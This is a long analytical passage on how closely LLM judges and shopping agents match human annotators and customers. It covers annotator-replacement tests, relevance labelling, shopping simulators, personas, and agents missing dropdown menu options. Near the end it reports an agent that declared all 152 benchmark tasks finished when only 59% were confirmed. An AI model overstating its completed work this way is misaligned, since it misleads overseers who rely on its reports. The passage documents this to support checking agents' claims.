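Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a standard. Their test asks whether a model represents a group of annotators at least about as well as one of its own members does. It works like this:

1. At least three people label the same sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are enough in most cases.
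2. Set one person aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining people's scores instead.
3. Whichever of the two has the better match wins the item. If they tie, both win it. Let *f* be the share of items that the model wins and *h* the share that the person wins.
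4. Use a paired t-test to check whether *f* is significantly greater than *h* − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

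Suppose three people label a product "full", "full" and "partial", and the model labels it "full". When the third person is set aside, the model wins because its label matches both of the remaining labels, while that person's matches neither. When the first person is set aside, the model and that person tie because they both chose "full", which matches one of the remaining two labels.

If three experts agreed with one another on all 100 products, the strict agent from the example would fail despite a Pearson correlation of 0.83. It would tie on 75 products and lose on 25, so *f* would be 0.75 and *h* would be 1. The gap of 0.25 is larger than even the most generous allowance.

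An agent with a milder bias could pass the test, however. If it marked down only 10 of the 50 fully relevant products, the gap would be 0.10, and with 100 products and an allowance of 0.2 it would beat all three experts. It would still underrate a fifth of the fully relevant products. The test measures how often a model is wrong but not in which direction, so the mean signed difference is still needed.

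Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The result on one dataset, which contains ratings of the quality of prompts for language models, closely resembles the Etsy comparison. The average correlation between annotators was 0.41. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings but won against only 4 of the 13 annotators, so it failed the test. GPT-4o mini had a barely higher correlation, 0.46, but won against 12. A correlation slightly above the human average therefore did not reliably show whether a model could replace an annotator.

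A model can also pass this test without judging the items if most of them have the same label. In a dataset of text summaries, experts gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. A model that always gave the top mark would win or tie on at least 89% of the items and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. Labels for a good search engine's results could easily be this lopsided, so a shop would probably need the same correction.

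Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, because careless work is easier to outperform. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report who the annotators were, how they were trained and how well they agreed with one another, and to justify the size of the allowance.

#### When different people label different products

The original test requires the same people to label every item, or at least many of them. In a large labelling operation, each person may label only a small part of the catalogue. Omar and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original test, designed a version for this situation.

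Their test draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each one. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one of the three with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if including it reliably lowers alpha by no more than a small margin, which by default is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α). If alpha for people alone were 0.54, alpha with the model included would have to stay above about 0.49.

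Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best prompting method for each, the models passed the test in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, so whether a model passes depends heavily on the task. One dataset had independent correct answers, which could be used to check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

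This test can't be run on the Etsy sample, because it needs three labels per item and each item there had two. The original test works with two people in principle, but Calderon and colleagues advise against it. Setting one person aside leaves only one other, so there is no group for the model to represent. A third label for each of the 287 items would have allowed a much stronger check.

Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the model share. If annotators never open a product's menus and the model has no access to their contents, both will wrongly give the green tumbler a lower score, and the tests will show perfect agreement.

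### When people disagree because their tastes differ

All of these methods treat disagreement between people mainly as noise. Averaging removes it, and high disagreement lowers the human ceiling. One objection is that some disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. If half of a shop's customers think a dress is "boho" and the other half don't, the average label describes neither group, and a low kappa does not mean that anyone is wrong.

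Whether this matters depends on the task. Relevance labels follow a guideline, so many disagreements are errors. Hosseini and colleagues found that people often confused brands or product types, such as accepting Lee jeans for a search for Levi's, even though the guidelines clearly covered such cases. They attributed these errors to fatigue. They also found disagreements that no guideline could fully settle, and some queries are inherently vague, such as "old money" or "dark academia", which name fashion styles. When people rate how much they trust a shopping assistant, there is no guideline, and the differences between their ratings are part of what the shop wants to learn.

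Asking annotators to label some products again a few weeks later could show how much of their disagreement is noise. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, most of it is noise. If each person is consistent but they differ from one another, the disagreement more likely reflects taste or different readings of the guidelines.

Omar and colleagues accept that their standard test is unsuitable when the aim is to represent different views. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. When the groups were very unequal in size, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it represented that group accurately. They suggest running the test within each group instead, and tried this on conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the annotators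 were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, and one also failed in two other groups.

A model can also agree with people too well. If it always gives the most common answer, adding it to a panel increases agreement and it passes the standard test, but a population of such shoppers would have none of the variety of real customers. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter test, which a model fails if it makes the panel either less or more consistent by more than the margin. This test needs far more data. In their simulations, a model exactly as noisy as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

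## How closely do agents match people across different shopping judgements?

Published figures on how often language models match people on shopping tasks range from about 1% to over 97%. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the model had to judge and what the researchers counted as a match. Agreement is highest on narrow questions that everyone answers from the same evidence, and lowest when an agent has to guess what a particular person will choose.

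### Checking a basket against a list

The highest figures come from *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at the Chinese retailer JD.com. It tests shopping assistants on requests that need several items, such as compatible PC parts, with coupons and a budget. A language model checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, for example whether an accessory fits the main product. The model doesn't play a customer, but its task is close to relevance labelling split into small checks.

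The researchers tested the judges on 700 decisions about 30 answers, all written by one model (Qwen3.6-27B). Two annotators made each decision independently, and an expert settled their disagreements. The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, matched the human verdict on 97.6%, 97.4% and 97.0% of the decisions, respectively.

However, nearly all of the decisions were passes. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that only 38 of the 700 were failures, so a judge that passed everything would have matched people on 94.6% of decisions. The judges differ more on the failures, which the benchmark is meant to find. Gemini caught 31 of the 38, GPT-5.5 caught 29 and Kimi caught 24. Kimi did worst on the quality of the written answer, where it caught only 7 of 19 failures.

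The judges agreed with the human verdicts at a kappa of between 0.68 and 0.77, while the two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53. As in the Etsy study, the models had the easier comparison, because an expert had already corrected the labels they were compared with.

High agreement on single decisions also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on the whole basket. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement, so one wrong decision can fail a good basket. Gemini made 17 mistakes, which would affect more than half of the 30 answers if each was in a different one. The 700 decisions all come from those 30 answers by a single assistant, so the sample is smaller than it looks. A stronger assistant might also fail in ways that are harder to spot.

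### Relevance labels

Raw agreement is much lower for relevance labels, even between people. Two annotators gave the same label to 64.1% of items at Etsy and 60.2% at Zalando, compared with 97.6% of decisions in *ComboShoppingBench*. Correcting for chance removes most of this gap. The annotators' kappa was 0.53 in *ComboShoppingBench*, and their weighted kappa was 0.54 at Etsy. These figures are roughly comparable because weighting makes no difference when there are only two possible labels, as in *ComboShoppingBench*, though kappa also depends on how common each label is.

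The Etsy and Zalando comparisons showed that models come fairly close to people at judging relevance. A model that matches people on about two-thirds of relevance labels can therefore be judging about as well as a person, but one that matches them on 97% of a checklist can still miss a third of the failures.

Some of the disagreement comes from questions that a guideline doesn't answer. Allegro's rules answer two such questions, about third-party phone cases and printer toner, so people and models have less to interpret.

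People and models can also reach similar levels of agreement while making different mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues blamed fatigue for many of the human errors at Zalando, and a tired annotator's errors are likely to be scattered. A model that misreads a guideline will probably repeat the error on every product the guideline covers, so averaging won't cancel it out.

Agreement may also vary by language. At Etsy, Handa and colleagues found that their query rewriting beat a simpler baseline by 3.47% for non-English queries overall, but by only 0.49% for a group of less common languages that included Hmong, Turkish, Hindi and Romanian. They suspect that models reason less well in these languages, which would affect both the rewriting and the scoring. They don't report the results of their human check separately for each language, so those results can't confirm this.

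### Choosing a product and rating the experience

The study of Amazon's Rufus assistant by Sun and colleagues set a much harder test, because each agent had to reproduce one particular person's behaviour. The 40 participants and their "digital twins", which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each did two tasks, giving 80 pairs of sessions. The paper's introduction gives the match rate as about 2%, but its results section gives 1.3%, which would be one pair out of 80.

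To interpret this figure, we need to know how often two people doing the same task choose the same product, which we can estimate roughly from the paper. About 23% of the participants' choices were duplicates. If 20 people did each of the four tasks, there are 760 possible pairs of people who did the same task. If each duplicated product was chosen by only two people, about nine of those pairs match, or 1.2%. The rate would be higher if several people chose the same product.

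So the twin may have matched its own person about as often as a stranger would have. With only one match, the study can't show whether the personas helped predict the product. It also doesn't show that the agents were worse at guessing than other people.

There is clearer evidence that the agents were too similar to one another, since 45% of their choices were duplicates. If a shop used them to forecast demand, the forecast would probably be concentrated on too few products.

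The agents seem to do much better at predicting whether someone buys at all, but every participant chose something to buy, so the result doesn't show that the agents could tell a buyer from someone who was only looking. The tasks encouraged the agents to put something in the cart, and they did so in 76 of their 80 sessions. Their F1 score was 0.9, while a program that always bought would have scored a perfect 1. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that really happened with the share of real purchases that were predicted.

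#### Survey ratings and comments

People and their agent twins gave similar average ratings for most survey questions, including how helpful, enjoyable and trustworthy Rufus was. They differed on satisfaction with the chosen product, which people rated 4.5 out of 5 and the agents 3.97. The paper concludes that agents overestimate satisfaction, but in these results they underestimated it. The paper also contradicts itself on who preferred Rufus to ordinary search, naming the agents in a heading and people in the text below it.

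Agents can match people's average rating even if each agent doesn't match the person it stands in for. For example, if people's ratings for trust ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 4, agents that always answered 4 would have the same average but miss the differences between people. The satisfaction ratings suggest this may be part of the problem, since they varied less among agents (a standard deviation of 0.59) than among people (0.91).

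The written comments differed more. One human participant was frustrated that Rufus had got their gender wrong and recommended men's clothes, and others disliked seeing fewer options than in an ordinary search. The agents rarely mentioned frustration and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organised. They were less satisfied than people with their choices but also less critical of the assistant, so a shop can't correct their feedback by adding half a point to every rating. A shop that surveyed agents to find faults would probably miss several that real customers noticed.

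### Predicting each step

An agent and a person can end up with similar results after behaving quite differently. Sun and colleagues' agents exchanged about as many messages with Rufus as people did, but they clicked on more recommended products (1.9 versus 1.2 per session) and far more of the suggested follow-up questions (0.78 versus 0.13). The agents' sequences of actions had an average similarity of 0.11 to those of their human counterparts, where 1 means identical.

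Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested the same ability on 31,865 real Amazon sessions from 3,526 users. At each step, a model received the page's simplified HTML and a record of what the user had seen and done so far, and predicted the user's next action. The best model that worked from a prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86% of actions correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Sun and colleagues used for their twins, predicted 9.34% correctly.

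Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, worked better. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 17.26% accuracy after training on recorded sessions. Those sessions didn't include users' reasons for their actions, so the researchers had another model write plausible ones for the training data. Without these invented reasons, accuracy was 16.67%.

An accuracy of 12% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people could predict the same clicks. Random clicking would do far worse, since a shopping page can have hundreds of links, but even a close friend might struggle to predict which of several similar lamps someone will click on. These models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

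The same study gives a more informative test of buying decisions, because only about 14% of its sessions ended in a purchase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 for predicting the outcome was 0.13, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.20. If the test sessions had the same mix of outcomes, a program that predicted a purchase every time would score 0.24, higher than any of the models that worked from a prompt alone. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher still, at 0.34.

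#### What the recordings leave out

A recording also captures only part of what a shopper does. *OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded people who shopped on Amazon as usual for four weeks. A browser extension logged their actions and occasionally asked them to explain one. The full dataset has 692 sessions from 51 people and 28,904 actions, two-thirds of which are scrolls. Model tests are based on a filtered version with 5,856 actions, which leaves out scrolling and some other actions. A model could therefore do well on these tests without reproducing how far people scroll or which products they look at and ignore.

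The researchers also had to infer purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now", because the extension protected privacy by not recording checkout details. Some of those shoppers may have changed their minds before paying.

#### Judging a whole session

A shop may not need an agent to predict every click correctly. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) assessed whether entire sessions looked realistic. Their agent, RecVerse, is based on the small model Qwen3.5-2B and sees pages as screenshots. They drew its training data from 5,274 real sessions on a large East Asian marketplace. They first trained it to imitate users' actions, then rewarded it for clicking and buying about as often as the real user and for choosing similar kinds of products.

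The researchers compared RecVerse with several other simulators, including RecAgent and Agent4Rec, which were not trained on shopping sessions and rely on text and prompts.

| | Real users | RecVerse | RecAgent | Agent4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-to-cart rate | 15.9% | 20.0% | 80.1% | 55.1% |
| Conversion rate | 13.5% | 4.9% | 64.3% | 31.0% |
| Match with the user's products (F1) | – | 7.2% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
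| Match with the user's product categories | – | 32.6% | 38.3% | 46.8% |

RecVerse behaves much more like real users overall, but Agent4Rec matches their choices better. Tang and colleagues attribute this to Agent4Rec's excessive activity, since an agent that picks more products has more chances to pick the right one. That may not fully explain the result, because picking more products would normally lower the share of picks that are correct, and Agent4Rec's share is also higher, at 9.4% to RecVerse's 7.4%. An agent that adds products to the cart more than three times as often as customers do would still be a poor guide to how much a shop will sell.

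RecVerse has the opposite problem with purchases, as its conversion rate is only about a third of the real one. A version based on a model twice the size came much closer to the real rate and also matched more of the users' choices.

People could still often tell RecVerse's sessions from real ones. Annotators who compared the two judged the real session more realistic 74% of the time, where 50% would mean they saw no difference. For STA, another simulator that works from screenshots, the figure was 98%.

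### Predicting the effect of a redesign

Agents can help a shop choose between two page designs if they respond to the difference between the designs as customers do, even if they don't match individual customers. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing SimGym's predictions with A/B tests at 50 shops from 16 countries, covering 11 product categories. The main version of the agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and saw a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

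The agents correctly predicted whether a new theme would raise or lower the add-to-cart rate in 77% of the shops. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.72. The researchers also tested weaker versions of the agent:

| Version | Correct direction | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 77% | 66–87% | 0.55 |
| No screenshots | 70% | 58–82% | 0.49 |
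| No screenshots, with the open model GPT-OSS | 59% | 47–71% | 0.41 |
| No memory | 42% | 30–54% | 0.00 |
| No buyer profile | 44% | 32–56% | 0.02 |
| No buyer profile or buying instructions | 51% | 38–64% | −0.14 |

Removing the screenshots lowered the result by seven percentage points, or three to four shops out of 50. The drop is surprisingly small for mainly visual redesigns, and it may be partly due to chance because the intervals overlap so much. Removing the agents' memory had a much larger effect. Without it, they did no better than random guessing, mostly because they got lost on the site.

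A coin toss may be the wrong baseline for the 77%. If most new themes improved sales, always predicting an improvement would be right more than half the time. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100%, because the A/B tests have random error. If a theme has almost no effect, repeating the test with real customers could easily give the opposite result.

The correlation is useful here because it accounts for the size of each change. A correct prediction matters more when a redesign cuts sales by a fifth than when it barely affects them, but the 77% counts both cases equally.

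The result also applies to a fairly specific situation. Li and colleagues chose shops with substantial visual changes and excluded tests that coincided with promotions or price changes. They measured results only for visitors they call skimmers, who looked around briefly and made up 26% of sessions. Another 59% of sessions ended immediately. The changes among skimmers had a correlation of 0.75 with those across all visitors, so a correct prediction for skimmers will sometimes be wrong for the shop as a whole. Predictions will probably be less accurate for smaller changes, such as a new button.

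### Do personas help or harm?

SimGym's results appear to contradict the Etsy study on whether personas help. Handa and colleagues dropped personas after one led an agent to mark down a toy because it came from China. Li and colleagues' agents, however, fell from 77% to 44% without their buyer profiles.

The results differ partly because the agents had different jobs. Whether an action figure matches a search for that figure doesn't depend on who is searching, and the annotators at Etsy labelled the products without a persona in mind. Giving the agent a persona therefore gives it reasons to depart from the labels it is supposed to match. Buying decisions, however, do depend on the customer. Visitors who mostly want bargains may respond differently to a shop's new theme than visitors who want luxury goods.

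The personas also differed. The Etsy researchers used an invented character with a career, hobbies and charity work, while SimGym builds its profiles from each shop's own traffic.

An earlier SimGym study by Castelo and colleagues, also at Shopify, suggests that this link to the shop matters. It compared real customers' behaviour at 20 shops before and after a change of theme, without a simultaneous A/B test. Agents with profiles from the shop's own traffic predicted the right direction in 69% of cases, compared with 62% for profiles from similar shops and 52% for no profile. With 20 shops, the gap between the first two is little more than one shop. The correlations differed more, at 0.64 with the shop's own profiles and 0.27 in both other cases.

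Some of the benefit of a profile may have little to do with customers' tastes. In the same study, agents without a profile ran out of steps more often (17% of sessions, compared with 10%), apparently because they had no guidance on how long to browse or what to look for. A neutral instruction on how to shop might have partly fixed this.

The later study may also overstate the value of profiles. Its standard buying instructions tell the agent to add a product to the cart only if it clearly fits the assigned profile. If the researchers kept that wording when they removed the profile, the agent was following an instruction that no longer made sense. Agents given neither a profile nor these instructions didn't have this problem, but they also did no better than chance.

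SimGym's evidence for using profiles to predict purchases is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't resolve Handa and colleagues' concern. The prejudice they found came from an agent whose persona favoured ethical brands, and SimGym's profiles include a score for interest in ethical sourcing. An agent could make the same unjustified assumption that "ethical" means "not Chinese" and still help to predict which theme sells more.

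Removing personas doesn't guarantee fair judgements either. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that varying the temperature leaves the underlying model's biases in place. Neither study measured how often agents penalise a product for its origin, with or without a persona. Researchers could measure this by changing only the country of origin on a set of listings and comparing how agents and real customers respond.

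More detail does not necessarily make a persona more useful. Sun and colleagues' participants took personality tests and described their daily routines, but the agents based on them almost never chose the same products as they did. The study did not test agents without personas, so it can't show whether the detail helped.

### Does favouring the top results make an agent more reliable?

Handa and colleagues argue that their agents are more reliable because the agents, like people, prefer products near the top of the search page, but people and agents may have different reasons for this preference. People often stop scrolling before they reach the products further down. The Etsy agents received all of the products in one list, without having to scroll. If Etsy changed its layout to fit more products on the screen, real customers would probably buy more from lower down, but the agents' list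 would stay the same.

The size of the effect matters too. Suppose a new search engine moves a popular product from fifth place to first, making customers three times as likely to buy it. If agents become ten times as likely to buy it, they will greatly exaggerate the benefit, even though they share customers' preference for the top. The ACES shopping experiment, described in the section on reviews, found that position effects differ between models. A shop's simulated sales could therefore change simply because it switched to a newer model.

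When agents label relevance, favouring products near the top of the results would be an error, since a green tumbler matches the query equally well in first or fiftieth place. The Etsy agents avoid this error by labelling each product separately. Their overall score then gives extra weight to the first ten products, which already accounts for customers giving those products more attention. When the agents' purchases also favour the top, the score counts position twice.

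## Why do agents miss what is in dropdowns and other hidden parts of a page?

In the Etsy study, an agent gave a tumbler a lower rating for the query "bridesmaid green wine tumbler" even though it came in green. Neither the product's description nor its image drew attention to the colour, which a shopper could find only by opening a dropdown menu.

Handa and colleagues print the agent's reasoning, most of which is sensible. The agent notes the tumbler's rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 917 reviews, the customers who liked it as a gift for bridesmaids, the reasonable price of $11.90 and the normal delivery time. It then writes that there is "no indication that it is available in the color green" and concludes that the tumbler fails on colour.

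The agent had received no sign of green, but the software hadn't given it the menu's list of colours, so it couldn't tell whether a tumbler came in green. The human annotators could, because they were free to open the listing.

### From "no sign of green" to "not green"

How much a missing word should count depends on how often sellers leave it out anyway. Suppose 40% of wine tumblers come in green, and sellers who offer green fail to mention it outside the menu 80% of the time. If a listing doesn't mention green, the chance that the tumbler comes in green is:

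0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60) = 0.35

The missing word lowers the chance only from 40% to 35%. If sellers left green out of the title 5% of the time, the chance would fall to 3%, and the agent's conclusion would be reasonable. These numbers are invented, but a seller who offers a dozen colours is unlikely to name them all in the title.

With a 35% chance of green, "partially relevant" is still the best single guess, assuming that a tumbler in the wrong colour counts as partially relevant. An agent that always guessed this way would label 65% of these listings correctly and the other 35% one step too low. This systematic error would make the average label 0.35 of a step too low, and running more agents on the same fields wouldn't reduce it.

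The prompt made it hard for the agent to do better. It includes no warning that the input leaves out a listing's colours and sizes, and none of its three labels means "can't tell".

The error could also affect the queries that OptAgent recommends. A query that brings up tumblers with "green" in the title will score higher than one that brings up equally suitable ones with green in the menu. The feedback that OptAgent uses to revise a query could include the false complaint about colour. Over many queries, this would favour sellers who put every option in the title. Handa and colleagues don't test for this effect.

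### Information that the software never collects

The tumbler's colour options were probably lost before the model started reasoning. Handa and colleagues say that the agent "fails to parse" the interactive parts of the website, but their list of extracted fields doesn't include a product's options. A better model would have received the same fields. It might have noticed that something was missing, but it couldn't have found out whether the tumbler came in green.

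Other systems leave options out on purpose. Allegro's model uses only the query and the product's name, so it will miss a colour or size that isn't in the name.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, dropped products with several options from their shopping experiments because choosing an option takes extra steps. This makes their comparisons cleaner, but their results can't show how agents deal with a colour menu. Agents may do worse than such experiments suggest on a marketplace where many products come in several colours or sizes.

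### What page code and accessibility trees leave out

An agent that reads the page's code is more likely to find the colour, but how likely depends on how the shop built the menu. Some shops use the browser's standard menu and list its options in the code. Others build their own menu and either include the options in the code but hide them until someone clicks, or load them only after the click.

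| Type of menu | Complete page code | Accessibility tree | Screenshot taken by automation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard browser menu | Options present even when closed | Usually present even when closed | Often missing even when open |
| Custom menu with hidden options | Present even when closed | Only when open | Only when open |
| Custom menu that loads its options | Only when open | Only when open | Only when open |

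The accessibility tree omits the options of a closed custom menu because a screen reader shouldn't read them out until the user opens the menu. The tree is therefore a fairly good record of what a user can reach at that moment, but an incomplete record of the product.

A page's complete code contains more than the visible page shows, but designers rarely give an agent all of it. Sun and colleagues removed the scripts. This does no harm if the browser has already built the menu, but if the list of colours is still only in a script, removing the script also removes the list. Cherep and colleagues gave their agents only the elements visible in the current window. The agents could scroll to see more of the page, but scrolling doesn't open a dropdown menu.

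Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleCUA*, used a stricter filter to collect training data for agents that operate computers. On web pages, their software removes elements that the styling hides or makes transparent. It also checks that each remaining element is the topmost one at its centre point. They recommend filtering aggressively because they think cleaner data is worth losing a few valid elements.

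Filtering out invisible page elements is a poor choice for judging products, because it removes the colours hidden in a closed menu. It makes sense for teaching an agent where to click, since clicking on something invisible does nothing. A shop that reuses a general-purpose browsing agent may also be using such a filter without realising that it affects relevance labels.

### Menus that don't appear in screenshots

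Screenshots can also miss an open dropdown menu, because the browser draws standard dropdowns itself, outside the page. Researchers usually control the browser with automation software such as Selenium or Playwright, and Liu and colleagues found that the screenshot functions of these tools don't capture such menus or the browser's own dialog boxes. In one of their examples, a screenshot taken by the operating system shows the open menu, but Playwright's screenshot of the same moment doesn't.

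An agent that sees only these screenshots can click the colour menu open, but the next screenshot will look the same. It may click again and close the menu, or conclude that the menu doesn't work. In either case, the record will show that the agent tried to check the colour, so the failure will look like a mistake by the model.

Liu and colleagues warn that the missing menus can make a task impossible and distort an evaluation. They say earlier papers on web agents hadn't explicitly discussed the problem. They changed their own test environment so that the options appear within the page.

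It's unclear how much this affects the shopping simulators in the previous section. RecVerse works from screenshots, so it could miss the options in standard dropdown menus, depending on how its marketplace builds the menus and how its software takes the screenshots. The main version of SimGym also receives the accessibility tree, which would usually still list the options.

### Agents that don't look

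An agent may not open a menu even when it can. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, an agent had at most ten actions, and the session ended as soon as it put something in the cart. Most sessions took far fewer than ten actions, which fits the idea that agents explore little before deciding. But this is weak evidence that they ignore menus, because each agent started with both product pages already open and the products had no options to check.

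A different test gives better evidence, although its agents reviewed web pages rather than shopped. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find features that would make the pages hard for people with disabilities to use. The test used working copies of four web applications, including a shop and its administration site. Human reviewers had already found the problems by operating the pages freely, and two reviewers had to agree on each one.

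One group of problems, called "Focus", requires the agent to interact with the page. It covers controls that don't visibly show when a keyboard user has reached them, and content that appears only after an interaction. There were 16 such problems, and the researchers ran each task three times. They also varied how much the prompt gave away:

| What the prompt named | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
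|---|---|---|---|
| The control and the exact check | 79% | 81% | 50% |
| Only the exact check | 6% | 31% | 27% |
| Only the general area | 2% | 10% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 reported the problem in about 39 of 48 runs when the prompt told it where to look and what to check, but in only about 5 when it had to work out both. The drop somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because an agent got no credit for reporting a different problem on the same page, even a real one. The sample is also small, and only some of the checks involve content that appears after an interaction.

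The Etsy prompt resembles the vaguest version of this task. The agent has to judge whether a product is relevant, but the prompt doesn't mention the colour menu or the need to check which options exist. An agent that could open the menu would probably do better with the question "Does the colour menu include green?", but someone would first have to know that the menu mattered.

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out what was limiting the agents. Raising the step limit from 25 to 50 didn't consistently help GPT-5.5. On the Focus tasks, its success rate with the most detailed prompt fell from 81% to 73%. Adding an explanation of the relevant accessibility standard didn't help either, and on one set of keyboard tasks it lowered the success rate from 94% to 73%.

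Giving the agent observations from the page worked much better. The researchers had a program move through each page with the keyboard and note which controls it could reach. They gave these notes to GPT-5.2 without saying which controls had a problem. GPT-5.2 then reported 67% of the affected controls, up from 10%, and its reports became more accurate. For missing focus indicators, the share rose from 3% to only 20%, so supplying evidence doesn't fix every kind of miss. Still, the results suggest that the agents often failed to gather evidence they could have used.

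### Agents that open a menu but mishandle it

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can operate individual controls when told exactly what to do. In one task, the agent has to filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros, while leaving two similar tables alone. The benchmark contains 2,910 tasks, 30 for each of 97 types of control, and a program checks the final result. Agents had 20 steps per task, while people typically needed two and took 4.8 seconds on average.

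Each model worked with four observation formats. Browser-Use, a software framework, provides both the page's structure and a screenshot, and lets the model take up to four actions per step. The accessibility-tree format also includes a screenshot. The numbered format labels each control in the screenshot so that the model can refer to it. With a plain screenshot, the model must give the coordinates of the point to click.

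| Model | Plain screenshot | Numbered screenshot | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

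GPT-5 mini solved 83.1% of the tasks with an accessibility tree but only 48.9% with plain screenshots. Part of that gap probably comes from the model clicking in the wrong place, because the two formats differ in how it acts as well as in what it receives. GPT-5.4, however, did slightly better with plain screenshots.

GPT-5.4 did better with plain screenshots than with the accessibility tree on uncluttered pages (86.1% of tasks solved versus 81.6%), but worse on moderately cluttered ones (72.6% versus 82.3%). Across all the models, moderate clutter lowered success by 14.3 percentage points with plain screenshots and by only 0.2 points with the tree. Product pages are often crowded with recommendations, delivery offers and several similar menus, so an agent's success on a clean test page may be a poor predictor of its success on them.

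#### How hard are dropdowns?

Agents solved 72.1% of the benchmark's tasks involving "disclosure" controls, compared with 86.3% for "discrete choice" controls. The disclosure average is lower mainly because the group includes window splitters (38.3%) and feeds that load more content as the user scrolls (53.3%). Agents averaged about 90% on the group's other three controls, which are accordions, collapsible sections and carousels, so the lower group average doesn't show that agents have trouble opening hidden sections.

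Dropdowns belong to the group of controls for choosing from lists, which is separate from discrete choice (checkboxes, radio buttons and switches). Agents succeeded in only 53.1% of tasks with the browser's standard dropdown menu, which puts it among the 15 hardest controls, although people needed an average of 1.4 steps.

ComponentBench also runs its agents through browser automation, so the missing menus that Liu and colleagues found in automation screenshots could help to explain its low score. If so, the score partly reflects a fault in the test set-up. The average covers all four observation formats, so it can't confirm this. Comparing the formats on standard menus alone would help to test it.

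The low score for scrolling feeds may matter for product pages too. Reviews or further search results may load only when the user reaches the bottom of the page, so an agent that stops scrolling early will miss them.

#### What goes wrong

Guan and colleagues used a program to sort 8,864 failed runs from five models by cause. In 19.9% of them, the agent had opened something or made a selection but lost it before finishing. On a product page, the agent might open the colour menu, then scroll before reading the options, which closes the menu. In another 11.6%, the agent didn't confirm its choice, for example by clicking "Apply".

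These shares are approximate because the program started with a likely cause for each type of control and revised it using the recorded actions. A language model that read the failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attributed 15.0% to lost selections or menus and 20.0% to missing confirmation. It attributed 31.6% to choosing the wrong control, compared with the program's 11.2%. The two sets of labels cover different models and also divide up the causes differently.

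Judging a tumbler is easier than these tasks in that the agent only has to read the colours, not select or confirm one, but harder in that no instruction tells it to open the menu. If an agent opened the colour menu on 30% of the listings where it matters, and read the options correctly 90% of the times it did, it would find the right colour on 27% of those listings. Reading the options perfectly would raise this only to 30%, while opening the menu every time would raise it to 90%.

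### Does the type of control itself make a difference?

To measure the effect of a dropdown, researchers would have to give an agent the same task on two pages that differ only in that control. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, September 2026) is a set of tasks designed for this. It has six mock websites in Russian, including a marketplace, a grocery service and a hotel booking site. Of its 152 tasks, 65 are originals and 87 are variants of these with the same instructions and test for success. For example, a hotel guest counter can be a popup, a pair of plus and minus buttons, a compact menu or a row of buttons.

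This is close to the comparison needed for the tumbler, whose colours a shop could put in a menu or show as buttons. But the published results combine the original tasks with the variants, so they don't yet show whether any type of control is harder than another.

The observation format mattered again. The model Qwen3.8-27B completed between 74% and 76% of tasks when it received the page's structure along with a screenshot, but 48% with screenshots alone. The software that ran the agent also differed between these tests, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

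They also show that an agent's report of its own work can be badly wrong. With one agent framework, OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but the websites' records confirmed only 59%. With another framework, OpenHands, the same model declared 64% of tasks finished and completed 63%. So if an agent reports that it checked the colours and found no green, a shop should look for a record that the agent opened the menu.

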